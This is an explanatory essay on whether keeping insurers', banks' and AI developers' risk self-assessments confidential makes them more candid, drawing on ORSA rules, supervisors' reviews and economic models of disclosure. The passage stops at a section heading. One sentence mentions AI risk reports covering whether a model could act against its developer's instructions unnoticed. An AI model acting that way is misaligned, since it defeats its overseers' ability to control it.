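# Whether confidentiality makes corporate risk self-assessments more candid

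## What is a confidential risk self-assessment, and what would count as candor in one?

A risk self-assessment is a firm's written account of the risks it faces and whether it can withstand them. Insurers and banks must write one regularly and give it to their supervisor, the public authority that examines a firm and can order it to change. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, have begun to write similar documents. An assessment is confidential when the supervisor may read it but the public may not. A common claim is that firms write more frankly when their assessments are confidential. Testing this claim takes some preparation because the rules differ on who signs an assessment and who may eventually see it, and because a frank report is hard to recognize.

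### How an insurer assesses itself

The most fully specified version is the insurance industry's Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), in which an insurer examines its risks and works out how much capital it needs to survive them. The European Union requires one under Solvency II, its law on insurers' finances. That law also imposes a Solvency Capital Requirement, which most insurers calculate with a standard formula. Because the formula is meant for the whole industry, it fits some companies badly, and each insurer must use its ORSA to assess how well the formula fits its own risks.

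The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority's *Own risk and solvency assessment* gives the text of the basic duty for insurers. An insurer must assess its overall solvency needs given its risks, its tolerance for risk and its strategy. It must also check that it continuously meets the capital rules, and judge how significantly its risks depart from the assumptions behind the capital requirement. It must do this regularly, and without delay after any significant change in its risks.

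Several people handle the report before the supervisor sees it. *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), the global standard-setter, gives an example. In it, the risk management department runs the process with the compliance staff and the actuaries. The head actuary may validate the results independently. A risk management committee challenges them, the board approves the capital targets, and the chief risk officer approves the final text. Internal audit gives an opinion on the procedures.

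European guidance gives the board a larger part. Under EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017 on Guidelines on own risk* (2015), the board should steer the assessment and challenge its results at least once a year. An insurer that only fills in templates has not complied. The insurer keeps four documents: a policy on how it conducts the assessments, a record of each one, an internal report, and a report for the supervisor. The record has to be detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate the work, and it should include the board's challenges. If the internal report has the right level of detail, the insurer may use it as the supervisor's report.

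Article 306 of the Solvency II delegated regulation, the more detailed law beneath the directive, fixes the contents of the supervisor's copy. According to EIOPA's *Own-risk and solvency assessment supervisory report*, it must present:

- the results, in numbers and in words, and the conclusions the insurer drew from them;
- the methods and main assumptions;
- the insurer's overall solvency needs, next to the regulatory capital requirements and the capital it actually has;
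- the extent to which the Solvency Capital Requirement fails to reflect the insurer's quantifiable risks, with a figure where the insurer has found significant deviations.

The insurer has two weeks after concluding the assessment to submit the report, under the article in EIOPA's *Deadlines*.

The fourth and last item on that list is the sensitive one, because a full answer may give the supervisor grounds to raise the insurer's capital requirement. Under the directive, the ORSA does not serve to calculate a capital requirement, so an insurer that decides it needs more capital than the formula produces does not automatically raise its own legal minimum. But a separate article lets the supervisor add to the requirement when an insurer's risks depart significantly from the formula's assumptions. A full answer is therefore a damaging admission, meaning a statement in a report that exposes the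 firm to a penalty, a restriction or a loss of reputation.

Britain kept the ORSA after leaving the EU. Its insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, expects the report to include evidence that the board signed it off, along with the conclusions and actions the board agreed (PRA, 2016). If a firm decides to accept a material risk, the report should explain why. The firm should also run a reverse stress test. Unlike an ordinary stress test, which calculates what a bad scenario would do to a firm's finances, a reverse stress test starts from failure and identifies what would cause it.

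### Who may read it

In the EU, the duty of secrecy falls on those who receive an insurer's confidential information. Under the rule in EIOPA's *Professional secrecy*, everyone who works or has worked for a supervisor, including outside auditors and experts, may pass on such information only in summary or aggregate form, so that nobody can identify an individual insurer. The rule makes an exception for criminal cases. If an insurer goes bankrupt or is being compulsorily wound up, its confidential information may also be disclosed in civil or commercial proceedings, unless it concerns third parties who tried to rescue the company.

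The same insurer must also publish a separate solvency and financial condition report. Amendments to the delegated regulation, which the law firm Ashurst expects to apply from 30 January 2027, revise its contents. Under the text from the Council of the EU, the insurer must use the public report to describe its material risk concentrations, its techniques for reducing risk and how it determined its overall solvency needs, and it must keep the report on its website for at least five years. A European insurer therefore describes many of the same risks to both its supervisor and the public. The amendments do not change Article 306, but they restate the test of materiality for what an insurer submits to its supervisor, under which information is material if omitting or misstating it could influence the supervisor's decisions or judgment.

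The United States adopted its ORSA after the financial crisis convinced state regulators that they needed to see the finances of the holding companies above insurers. According to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states draft common rules, it voted to adopt the ORSA in November 2011. NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012) is a template that each state can enact. It covers insurers with at least $500 million in yearly premiums, and those in groups with at least $1 billion, though a commissioner can demand an ORSA from a smaller company in trouble. The insurer conducts the assessment at least once a year and files a summary report.

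The commissioners' guidance manual, with its 2025 edits (NAIC, 2025), divides that summary into three parts: how the insurer manages risk, how exposed it is to each material risk in normal and stressed conditions, and whether the group has enough capital now and over its business plan. The content should match what management and the board receive. The chief risk officer, or an equivalent executive, signs to attest, to the best of their belief and knowledge, that the insurer applies the process it describes and that the board has a copy. The signer does not attest that the assessment of the risks is right or complete, and the penalty in the model act itself is for filing late.

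The American model act defines the ORSA as a "confidential internal assessment". The report is exempt from public-records laws and subpoenas, litigants cannot obtain it or use it as evidence in a private civil action, and nobody who received it under the commissioner's authority may testify about it in one. The Rhode Island Legislature's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Act* is one of the state laws that contain these rules. The commissioner may share the report with other regulators and with consultants who agree in writing to keep it confidential.

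NAIC justifies the secrecy on commercial grounds, because the reports will contain trade secrets and publication could put an insurer at a competitive disadvantage. It does not mention candor. The rules keep the report from competitors, plaintiffs and journalists, but not from the commissioner, who has the most direct power over the insurer and may use the report in any regulatory or legal action that forms part of the job. NAIC's manual also gives insurers a reason to look good to the commissioner. It advises them to consider whether the report demonstrates the strengths of their risk management, and notes that a company whose framework suits its risks may not need as deep an examination as one with a weaker framework.

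### Banks and AI developers

The bank counterpart to the ORSA is the Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process, or ICAAP. It came out of the international Basel II agreement of 2004, which requires a bank to judge how much capital its risks require and a supervisor to review that judgment. As with the ORSA, the bank writes the document for the supervisor and keeps it from the public, though it publishes other figures on its capital. But the ICAAP has more direct financial consequences than the ORSA. European bank supervisors use it when they decide how much capital a bank must hold above the common minimum, so a bank that describes a weakness in detail may have to hold more capital within the year.

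In an AI risk report, a developer describes the severe risks of its models and the measures it has taken against them. These reports typically cover whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or could act against its developer's instructions without anyone noticing. Their readership is more mixed than in finance. Developers publish some reports in full and others with redactions, and a government office or an outside evaluator may see more than the public does. Laws in the EU and California now require some of this reporting. AI risk reports have no agreed counterpart to an insurer's capital ratio, so readers have to rely almost entirely on the wording.

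### What candor is

Candor here means telling the reader what the firm knows about its risks, including facts that count against the firm. A report's length is a poor guide to its candor. A firm can hide a bad number deep in a long report about as effectively as it can omit one, and the PRA lists being "not too long" among the marks of good ORSA reports.

Accuracy comes closer to candor, but a firm can have either without the other. An insurer might give its best estimate of the loss from a flood and explain its doubts about the model, then suffer a flood that causes three times that loss. Its report would have been candid but inaccurate. An accurate report that isn't candid is more awkward for a supervisor. The IAIS describes a hypothetical small motor insurer with a solvency ratio (the capital it has, divided by the capital it must have) of 180%, against a target of 150%. After a shock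 to its claims, the ratio drops to 90%, below the legal requirement. A report that gave the current ratio and the target but left out the ratio after the shock would contain no errors.

Candor is also different from willingness to publish. A company can tell its supervisor everything and still have good reason to keep its expansion plans from a rival. If candor meant openness to the public, no confidential report could be candid, and the definition alone would settle whether confidentiality makes reports more candid.

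The following paragraph is an invention, built on that hypothetical motor insurer:

> Severe weather can increase the company's claims. The company manages this risk through prudent underwriting and a reinsurance program that the board reviews every year. It runs regular stress tests and monitors emerging developments closely. Its solvency ratio is 180%, comfortably above its target of 150%.

This is boilerplate, stock wording that would fit almost any firm, so the reader learns little about this one. Only the two ratios are specific to this insurer, and both make it look good. The supervisor cannot tell from the paragraph why it contains so little information.

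Perhaps the risk team ran a storm test and got the 90%, and a senior manager struck it out before the report was sent. In that case the firm knows about the risk and is hiding it. Or perhaps nobody ran a storm test, and the firm has nothing to hide because it has not looked. The American manual's standard is fairly lenient about this, since the commissioner expects the report to include all the material risks "identified by the insurer", and this insurer left out none that it had identified. Or perhaps the team ran the test and the board argued about the result for an hour, but whoever drafted the report pasted in last year's stock phrases. This could easily happen where insurers treat the ORSA as a compliance exercise or hand the first one to outside contractors, as IAIS observes of new regimes.

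Confidentiality would affect these failures differently. It might plausibly persuade a firm to stop hiding things. It might also reduce stock phrases, if they come from fear of outside readers rather than habit. It could help a firm that has not looked only indirectly, by making the firm less afraid of what it might find. An examiner with access to the insurer's files can partly tell these cases apart. If the record of the ORSA contains no storm test, the insurer did not look. When there is a test, the examiner still has to decide whether the insurer was concealing something or drafting lazily, and earlier drafts may be the only evidence.

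### Recognizing candor on the page

A candid version of the same paragraph, with more invented figures, might run:

> A severe hailstorm is the event most likely to ruin the company. In the company's test, such a storm causes €67 million in claims. Reinsurance pays at most €40 million of that, so capital falls from €54 million to €27 million, below the required €30 million, and the solvency ratio from 180% to 90%. In January two reinsurers refused to sell the company more cover. The test may be too mild because staff still process claims by hand, and after last June's storm the company needed eleven weeks to learn its losses. In March the board considered leaving the two worst-hit districts and decided to stay, because they bring in 30% of premiums.

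The clearest sign of candor is detail specific to the firm. A competitor could reuse the earlier paragraph by changing two numbers, but it could not reuse this one. Such detail is good evidence that an assessment is not boilerplate, but weaker evidence that the firm is not hiding anything, since a firm can be precise about everything except its worst problem.

Admissions that could harm the firm or its directors are stronger evidence of candor. The 90% figure gives the supervisor a reason to intervene. The sentence about the board may be worse for the people involved, because it shows that the directors knowingly accepted the risk. But counting admissions is not enough to measure candor, because a well-run firm has fewer to make, and a shrewd one may admit that its claims system is outdated in the hope that nobody asks about its reinsurance.

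The remaining sign is agreement with what an outside examiner later finds. Suppose inspectors read the reinsurance contracts and claims files in the autumn and find that the cover stops at €40 million and that the company was slow to count its losses after the June storm. Both facts were already in the candid paragraph, but neither was in the boilerplate. Agreement is the best of the three signs because it is hard to fake, but it depends on knowledge as well as candor. An honest insurer that never ran the test would also fail to match the inspectors' findings. Agreement also proves little if the inspectors based their findings on the company's own report.

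It is also the sign that outsiders can check least often. European supervisors may release what they learn from an insurer's files only in a form that doesn't identify anyone, and American commissioners need the insurer's written consent to publish its report. Most of what the public can learn about the candor of ORSAs therefore comes from supervisors' general accounts of what they have read.

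## Why would a private reader make a firm franker?

Supervisors also supply the usual argument for keeping assessments confidential: firms speak freely only if nobody but the supervisor will see what they say. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin, 2015) quotes a vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, who told Congress in 1999 that banks need to know their supervisors will hold what they provide "in the strictest confidence". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, likewise says that without protection, banks would be "apprehensive about openly sharing information" that could turn the public against them (OCC, 2026).

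Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The firm knows of a weakness.
2. If the public learned of the weakness, the firm would pay for it through runs, lawsuits, rivals or bad press.
3. If only the supervisor learned of it, the firm would pay less.

A firm discloses a risk when doing so would harm it little enough. It will therefore tell a supervisor in confidence what it would not tell the public, even if it is not honest by nature.

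The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that hiding the weakness from the supervisor harms the firm more than admitting it. Telling the supervisor may do the firm less harm than telling everyone, but telling nobody would do even less unless silence also has consequences. Silence could be worse for the firm because the supervisor is likely to find out and punish it, or because the firm wants the supervisor's help. People who make the argument rarely mention this premise.

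### Prescott's two costs

The best-known economic version of this argument comes from Edward Prescott, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. His *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008) argues that publishing what supervisors learn makes it more expensive for them to learn it. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explain the reasoning without the mathematics. A supervisor cannot see everything inside a bank, so it relies partly on what the bank provides. If the supervisor publishes its conclusions, a bank that provides bad news has to deal with the market's reaction as well as the supervisor's. That makes little difference to a healthy bank, but it gives a troubled bank a reason to withhold information just when the supervisor most needs it. The supervisor must then accept worse information or spend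 more to get it.

Prescott goes further and argues that the law should also stop banks from publishing the results themselves. American examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on the CAMELS scale, named for the six things they grade, including capital, management and earnings. If banks could publish their ratings, those with a 1 would do so at once. Investors would then assume that the rest had a 2 or worse, so banks with a 2 would publish to avoid being mistaken for 3s. Eventually only the worst banks would withhold their ratings, and investors would infer that those ratings were bad. Voluntary publication would therefore reveal nearly as much as compulsory publication.

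That unraveling depends on Prescott and Slivinski's explicit assumption that a bank cannot publish a fake report. The assumption is reasonable for a rating that an examiner writes, but much less so for an ORSA or an ICAAP, because the firm writes those itself. A weak insurer could publish a flattering self-assessment about as easily as a strong insurer could, so investors would learn little from which insurers published.

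Prescott and Slivinski also make an exception for the American stress tests of 2009, which covered the 19 largest banks. The government ran those tests to restore investors' confidence, which it could not have done without publishing the results.

### Whether the firm knows

The argument assumes that the weakness is already in the firm's files. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) drop that assumption in *Regulating a Model*. In their model, a bank decides how much to find out about its own risks, and the regulator decides how hard to look for what the bank has found.

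In the paper's numerical example, a bank owes $1, has $1 in cash and some other assets, and can put the cash into a project that will return either $2 or nothing. The project's chance of success is 10%, 40%, 40% or 80%, depending on which of four equally likely situations the bank is in. Its expected return exceeds its $1 cost only in the fourth situation. But the bank's owners would also gain from investing in the second, because the other assets are worth little there and the creditors would bear much of the loss if the project failed. The bank can run a precise test, which identifies the situation, or a crude one, which shows only whether the bank is in the worst situation.

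Suppose the regulator sees every result. If the bank ran the precise test, the regulator would permit the project only in the best situation, and the owners' expected gain would be 0.15. If the bank ran the crude test, the regulator would permit the project in all but the worst situation, because the project pays on average across the other three, and the owners' expected gain would be 0.185. The bank therefore runs only the crude test. If the regulator instead agrees to look only at the crude result, the bank runs both tests and uses the precise one privately to avoid the project in the third situation, where it would hurt owners and creditors alike. The regulator prefers this outcome, even though it knows less than the bank.

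The result depends on the numbers. If the bank owes $0.80 instead of $1, its owners have more of their own money to lose, and it runs the precise test even when the regulator sees everything. But the example is a problem for the candor argument, because the bank stays ignorant out of fear of the regulator, and keeping the results from the public doesn't remove that fear. The motor insurer that never ran a storm test could have avoided it for the same reason.

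### What publication costs

Bank regulators mention runs more than any other harm from public disclosure. *Full Disclosure, Market Discipline, and Risk Taking*, by Doty, Mahaffey and Goldstein, three lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the American practice of supervising banks in confidence to regulators' fear of runs and their doubt that the public could understand an examination report. Because the fear is that depositors can empty a bank in days, it applies less to industries such as motor insurance, whose customers have no savings to withdraw.

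Even for banks, the evidence is weaker than regulators' confidence in it suggests. Hamid Mehran, a financial economist, and Chester Spatt, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon, call the fear of runs "likely a myth" in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings*. They point to two leaks that were not followed by runs. In October 2023 the press reported supervisors' concerns about regional banks, and in July 2024 it emerged that the OCC had given 11 of 22 large banks a 3, or "fair", for operational risk and governance. Two leaks cannot settle the matter, and a 3 is a middling grade. A leak that a named bank had a 5 would be a harder test. In an earlier post on the same blog, *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability*, Mehran and Spatt acknowledge that they had not checked whether the leak about regional banks hurt those banks'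 share and bond prices.

Deutsche Bank's experience shows what a different kind of disclosure can cost. On July 22, 2014, its shares fell 3% after the press reported that American regulators had criticized it. The bank raised $11.5 billion in new equity that month, which two senior employees credited to a whistleblower's attempt to alert investors. The publicity did not come close to ruining the bank, and it may have helped to repair the weakness.

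The harm from disclosure also depends on the state of the economy. Pierre Chaigneau argues in Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests When Is Full Disclosure Too Much Information* that in good times creditors know banks are healthy on average, so details about each one can only set off runs on the weak ones. In a crisis, he thinks the regulator should publish each bank's results to keep the whole system from collapsing.

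Lawsuits are an uncertain reason for silence, because a company that admits a flaw gives plaintiffs something to quote, but one that hides it gives them a better case if it comes out. In 2024 a shareholder sued the American lender NYCB, claiming that it had failed to disclose losses on real estate. American insurance commissioners justify the secrecy of the ORSA by citing concern about rivals, but this concern applies to less information than the other reasons for silence do. For example, it hardly justifies withholding that staff still process claims by hand.

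Disclosing weaknesses to the public does harm firms, but the harm varies greatly between them and may be small for an ordinary weakness at an ordinary insurer.

### A reader with powers

The main objection to the candor argument is that a supervisor can act against a firm because of what it discloses. According to Philadelphia Fed (2014), American banks rated 3 or worse face closer scrutiny, and those rated 4 or 5 may have to tighten their controls on lending or raise new capital. A European insurer whose ORSA reports a poor fit with the standard formula likewise risks a higher capital requirement. A newspaper cannot impose any of these measures, so a firm with a serious weakness might reasonably prefer a week of bad press to two years under a restriction on its business.

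Mehran and Spatt reverse the usual argument. They suggest that banks keep bad news out of their public statements partly because they fear how regulators would respond. Regulators are certain to respond with scrutiny, which would take away some of managers' freedom to run the bank, whereas a lawsuit over withholding the news is only a possibility.

Defenders of confidentiality can fairly reply that the supervisor reads the assessment whether or not the public does, so the firm faces the supervisor's powers either way and publication only adds to the risk. Prescott's argument requires no more than that. But it shows only that confidentiality makes an admission less risky. If the supervisor's likely response is severe enough to silence the firm, keeping the assessment confidential won't make it candid.

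Berlin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, raises a second difficulty. He accepts that weak banks would stop admitting their problems if examination results were published, and he writes that keeping the results secret would be enough if the supervisor's actions were secret too. But investors notice when a supervisor stops a bank's dividend or makes it raise capital. A bank that expects this still has a reason to hide its problems, even if what it tells the supervisor stays confidential.

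In Berlin's model, a bank is either strong or weak, and it knows which. A weak bank ought to hold more capital, because otherwise its owners have too little at stake to run it properly. Capital is expensive, so the weak bank would rather pass for a strong one. The supervisor tests every bank that claims to be strong, and the test reveals the truth with probability *m*. The worst the supervisor can do to a bank that lied is make it raise the capital it should have raised anyway.

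On these terms a weak bank has little reason to confess. Suppose the supervisor requires no extra capital from banks that appear strong. A weak bank that lies then escapes the requirement whenever the test fails, which happens with probability 1 − *m*. It will tell the truth only if confessing gives it at least as good a chance of escape:

chance that a bank escapes after confessing ≥ 1 − *m*

If the test catches 70% of weak banks, for instance, the supervisor has to excuse 30% of those that confess. Economists call this leniency forbearance, and its drawback is that the excused banks go on operating with too little capital. Investors also know that some banks without extra capital are weak ones the supervisor excused, and they charge for that risk when they lend without insurance.

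A supervisor that publishes its findings gets no confessions and excuses nobody. It has to test every bank, and when a test reveals nothing, it makes the bank raise capital in case it is weak. Berlin compares the two policies, and his result reduces to:

advantage of publishing = (1 − *m*)*G* − (1 − *q*)*c*

Here *q* is the probability that a bank is strong and *c* is the cost of a test. *G* is the net benefit of imposing capital on banks that the test fails to classify, instead of excusing them. It is positive under Berlin's assumptions. As the test improves, *m* rises and the first term shrinks, so secrecy becomes more attractive. Publication wins when the test is poor. (The formula applies only when the test is good enough for confessions to be worth buying. With a worse test the supervisor would have to excuse so many weak banks that it would do better to demand capital from all of them.)

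Berlin's model produces an odd result for the candor argument. The supervisor with the poorest tools most needs frank banks, and so confidentiality, but it must also offer banks the most in return for frankness, because a weak bank has so little to fear from lying to it.

Prescott and Berlin disagree less than they seem to, because their arguments suit different cases. Prescott's suits a routine examination whose consequences stay inside the bank, and Berlin's suits a stress test that ends with a canceled dividend. Both arguments depend on how heavily the supervisor can punish a lie. Berlin notes that with very large penalties secrecy would always be the better policy, since the supervisor would have to give up almost nothing to get the truth. Actual penalties seem to be much smaller. Sizova (2023), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, finds that they fail to deter banks from misreporting their risks.

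### Two readers at once

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that a second reader can improve the bank's relationship with the first as well as spoil it. Prescott and Berlin both assume that the second reader spoils it. Cheap talk means claims that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check. In the model, a speaker knows which of two situations is true, and each of two listeners chooses an action according to what she believes. In private, the speaker tells one listener the truth if, in both situations, he does better when she believes the truth than when she believes the lie. In public, he has to tell both listeners the same thing, so he adds up what he gains or loses with each.

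Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak insurer gains 2 by admitting its weakness to the supervisor rather than passing for strong, perhaps because early help is valuable, but loses 5 by admitting it to the public. It would tell the supervisor the truth in private, but admitting the weakness publicly would give it a total of −3, so in public it lies to both. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and it is the case that the candor argument describes. If the public loss were 1 instead of 5, the total would be +1, and the insurer would tell everyone the truth, including the public, to whom it would never have admitted the weakness separately. They call this one-sided discipline.

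If admitting weakness to the supervisor also hurts the insurer, it will not be truthful whether it reports to the supervisor, the public or both. Keeping the report from the public then makes the insurer no more candid. This is another form of the objection about the supervisor's powers.

Public statements may be more credible when a company is tempted to lie to two audiences in opposite directions. For example, it may want lenders to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. Neither would believe it in private, but both may believe what it tells them together. Banks and insurers seldom benefit from this because they want to look safe to everyone. An AI developer that wants investors to think its model is powerful and officials to think it is harmless might be closer to this case.

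In this simple model, a speaker who would be truthful with each listener alone will also be truthful in front of both. This rule can fail when there is a third type of speaker. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, finds cases with three types in which the speaker can convey information privately but no public statement is credible. A laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, confirms that adding a listener changes what the speaker communicates.

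The model's greater limitation is that a supervisor can check some of the claims in a risk self-assessment. It can compare a solvency ratio with the accounts and punish the firm if the ratio is false. The model best fits claims that are harder to check, such as a judgment that the firm's culture is sound or that a risk is remote.

### The argument in American law

American law adopted the argument in the bank examination privilege, which lets bank regulators keep examination records from litigants and the public. Berlin cites a 2003 OCC letter that refers to court decisions justifying supervisory confidentiality partly by the need for frank communication between bankers and examiners. The Freedom of Information Act separately exempts reports on the examination, operation or condition of financial institutions from the public's right to federal records. A national bank also generally needs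 the OCC's approval before it may disclose an examination report or supervisory correspondence, as the agency's *Bank Supervision* (2026) explains.

Doty and colleagues note that the banking statutes protect examination reports but don't establish a general preference for secrecy, and that regulators, rather than Congress, created the rest of this system.

One of those regulators, the OCC, proposed in August 2026 to loosen its rules. In its view, they put too much weight on confidentiality, get in the way of ordinary business such as merger talks, and prevent the public from seeing how the agency does its job. The OCC still repeats the candor argument in full in the proposal, including the risk of runs. According to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), under the proposal a bank could share supervisory information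 without prior approval with affiliates, service providers and up to two possible merger partners, among others, mostly under confidentiality agreements. The public could ask for the records after 25 years. The FDIC proposed similar changes in June.

Under the proposal, a document that a bank wrote for its own purposes would be confidential in the regulator's hands but not in the bank's. A self-assessment prepared in response to the supervisor would stay protected, but the blunt internal memo behind it might not, so a cautious bank could write fewer blunt memos. Simpson Thacher doubts that the proposal makes it much clearer whether internal papers that discuss regulatory problems are protected.

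Universities had less success with a similar argument. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a university had to give the confidential peer reviews in its tenure files to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates discrimination at work. The university argued that scholars write candidly about colleagues only because they expect confidentiality, and that if the Commission could read the reviews, reviewers would hold back, committees would stop relying on the reviews, and less qualified people would get tenure.

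The Court refused to create a privilege. It did not dispute that confidentiality mattered to peer review, but held that the need to uncover discrimination weighed heavily against a privilege, and that Congress had given the Commission access without making an exception for such files. When the university reframed its claim as one of academic freedom under the First Amendment, the Court called the injury "speculative". Some peer review systems already operated without confidentiality. Even the university's proposed rule would have let the Commission obtain some reviews, so reviewers could not have counted on complete secrecy. The Court also thought that while some reviewers might become less candid, others might support their judgments with specific examples to protect themselves against claims of bias.

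That last remark also applies to risk reports. An author who expects a hostile reader can fall back on stock phrases or document everything. Neither the Court nor the university had data on which response was more common.

The case is an imperfect guide to banks. The peer reviewers were individuals writing about other people, whereas a bank writes about itself and has more to lose. Congress wrote an exception for bank examination reports into the Freedom of Information Act but had made none for peer reviews. The reader in dispute was also different, since the university wanted to keep its files from a government agency, whose staff faced criminal penalties for publishing them before a case began. In effect, the university claimed that an official reader with powers is enough to destroy candor. Banking regulators are such readers themselves, so they can hardly accept that claim.

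### The case for publishing

Most people who want supervisors to publish their findings don't deny that candor would suffer, but they think other things matter more, beginning with the conduct of supervisors. Mehran and Spatt report from conversations with supervisors that examiners often put off a downgrade for several quarters, even when a bank is clearly in poor condition, because they fear being wrong and expect the bank's managers to fight back. With large banks, they may warn repeatedly that a downgrade is coming and never issue it. Mehran and Spatt also cite a study that found regulators nearly 44% less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobby. Outsiders cannot see any of this while the ratings are secret.

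Their main example is Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. Supervisors knew of problems by December 2021 and warned the bank's managers throughout 2022, but the market learned of its condition only days before the collapse. They argue that publication would have put pressure on the bank to fix its problems and on the supervisors to act. Prescott and Slivinski concede in a footnote that disclosure may force a supervisor to intervene early and so reduce the deposit insurer's losses.

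Yet the example is weaker evidence than it seems. Mehran and Spatt admit that publishing the supervisors' assessments most likely would not have helped, because the assessments were inadequate. Outsiders needed better information about the bank's bonds and uninsured deposits. That is a reason to publish facts about banks, but not necessarily what supervisors think of them or what banks confess to supervisors.

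Some options fall between confidentiality and full disclosure. In a speech reported by ABA Banking Journal, Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the FDIC, suggested that regulators consider making large banks disclose significant findings, such as an examiner's concern about weak controls, along with management's explanation. The Federal Reserve already publishes totals. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. Totals are safe to publish because they don't identify individual banks, but for the same reason they put no pressure on any particular bank. Readers also can't tell from them whether the banks got better or the grading got easier.

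Prescott argues that publication would make banks less truthful. Mehran and Spatt answer that supervisors should publish anyway and raise the penalties for lying. Their answer is consistent, since a large enough penalty can outweigh any harm a bank expects from publication. But a penalty deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the lie.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, an insurer has found a flaw in its reinsurance and must decide whether to mention it in a report. If the report is public, admitting the flaw costs the insurer 10 in lost business and bad press. Whether or not the report is public, the supervisor acts on the admission, which costs the insurer 4, but the supervisor's help in fixing the flaw is worth 1. If the insurer hides the flaw and someone discovers it, the insurer loses 20.

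Admitting the flaw costs the insurer 10 + 4 − 1 = 13 in a public report and 4 − 1 = 3 in a confidential one. Hiding it costs 20 times the chance of discovery. The insurer therefore admits the flaw in a public report if the chance of discovery exceeds 13/20, or 0.65, and in a confidential one if it exceeds 3/20, or 0.15.

| Chance of discovery | Expected cost of hiding | Cost of admitting in confidence | Cost of admitting in public | What the insurer does |
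|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 3 | 13 | Hides the flaw in both reports |
| 0.30 | 6 | 3 | 13 | Admits it only in confidence |
| 0.70 | 14 | 3 | 13 | Admits it in both reports |

Confidentiality makes a difference only between 0.15 and 0.65. Below that range, the insurer hides the flaw even from the supervisor, and above it, the insurer discloses the flaw to everyone.

So far the chance of discovery has been the same for both kinds of report, which favors confidentiality. A public report has more readers, and some know things the supervisor doesn't. A reinsurer may notice that the report describes a contract it never signed, and an employee may recognize a sentence as false. Suppose the chance of discovery is 0.3 when only the supervisor reads the report and 0.7 when the public reads it too. The insurer admits the flaw in confidence, because admitting it costs 3 and hiding it costs 6.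 It also admits the flaw in public, where admitting it costs 13 and hiding it costs 14, so in this example confidentiality no longer makes the insurer more candid. But if public readers raised the chance of discovery only to 0.6, hiding the flaw would cost 12, and the insurer would leave it out of the public report.

Confidentiality matters over a range of discovery chances whose width is the cost of publication divided by the cost of discovered concealment. Here that is 10/20, or half of all possible chances. Doubling the cost of discovered concealment to 40 halves the width. A more severe supervisory action moves the range upward without changing its width. With a 0.3 chance of discovery, the insurer will hide the flaw from the supervisor as well if the supervisor's action would cost it more than 7.

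Confidentiality may also protect a firm that lies. In the example, discovered concealment costs the insurer 20 no matter who discovers it. But part of that loss would usually come from bad press, and a supervisor bound to secrecy may punish the insurer without telling anyone. If bad press accounts for 10 of the 20, a lie in a confidential report costs only 10 when the supervisor finds it. The insurer then confesses in confidence only if the chance of discovery exceeds 0.3, the point at which hiding and confessing cost the same.

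## How frank are the confidential assessments that insurers write?

Supervisors in Europe, Asia and the United States have published general accounts of the ORSAs they receive, covering several hundred reports in total. They similarly complain that insurers describe ordinary risks at length but often omit the reasoning behind their figures, test themselves against mild shocks and write little about what the board did. Several also found improvement, and one found that insurers' forecasts tended to be too pessimistic.

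### Long reports with little in them

By 2017, most German insurers had each submitted two or three reports, which the country's financial supervisor, BaFin, analyzed. BaFin's *ORSA Reports* (2017) gives no sample size but describes good progress overall. Many insurers covered their market, default and underwriting risks in detail, and many discussed risks that the capital formula ignores, such as damage to their reputation. But the reports, though mostly long, lacked some essential results. Insurers stated figures and conclusions without the assumptions or calculations behind them, so BaFin could not always follow them. Many also described in general terms how they organize risk management and what the rules require, which BaFin told them to leave out.

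The data were usually old, with many insurers running the assessment late in the year on figures from the previous year's accounts. The reports also contained little about the role of senior managers, who should shape the assessment and use it in strategic decisions. Most insurers simply asserted that they had met these requirements. BaFin often could not tell how managers had influenced the assessment or whether the results had affected any decision.

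Hong Kong's supervisor found similar wording in the first round of 120 reports under a guideline that took effect in 2020. The Insurance Authority's *Key Observations from the First ORSA Reports* quotes insurers that set out to "maintain a sound capital position", a goal that suits almost any solvency ratio. Some executive summaries contained only a statement that the insurer had complied with the guideline. In other reports, the stock phrase conflicted with the numbers. One insurer said it had no appetite for breaches, but set its capital target so close to the legal requirement that a modest loss could cause a breach.

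The NAIC's adviser on risk management, Elisabetta Russo, had reviewed some 70 American insurers' ORSA reports by May 2016 and found them short on business strategy, according to Carrier Management (2016). Confidentiality should have made strategy easy to include, since American law protects the ORSA largely for the sake of trade secrets, such as a plan to enter a new market. The reports also lacked stress tests of all the key risks. After an earlier pilot, the NAIC had told insurers to make their reports more transparent to state regulators, according to *US Orsa pilot reports lack clarity*. The consulting firm PwC cautioned in 2015 that the insurers willing to join the pilots probably had more mature risk management than most. If so, the pilots may have made the industry look better than it was.

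### Mild stress tests

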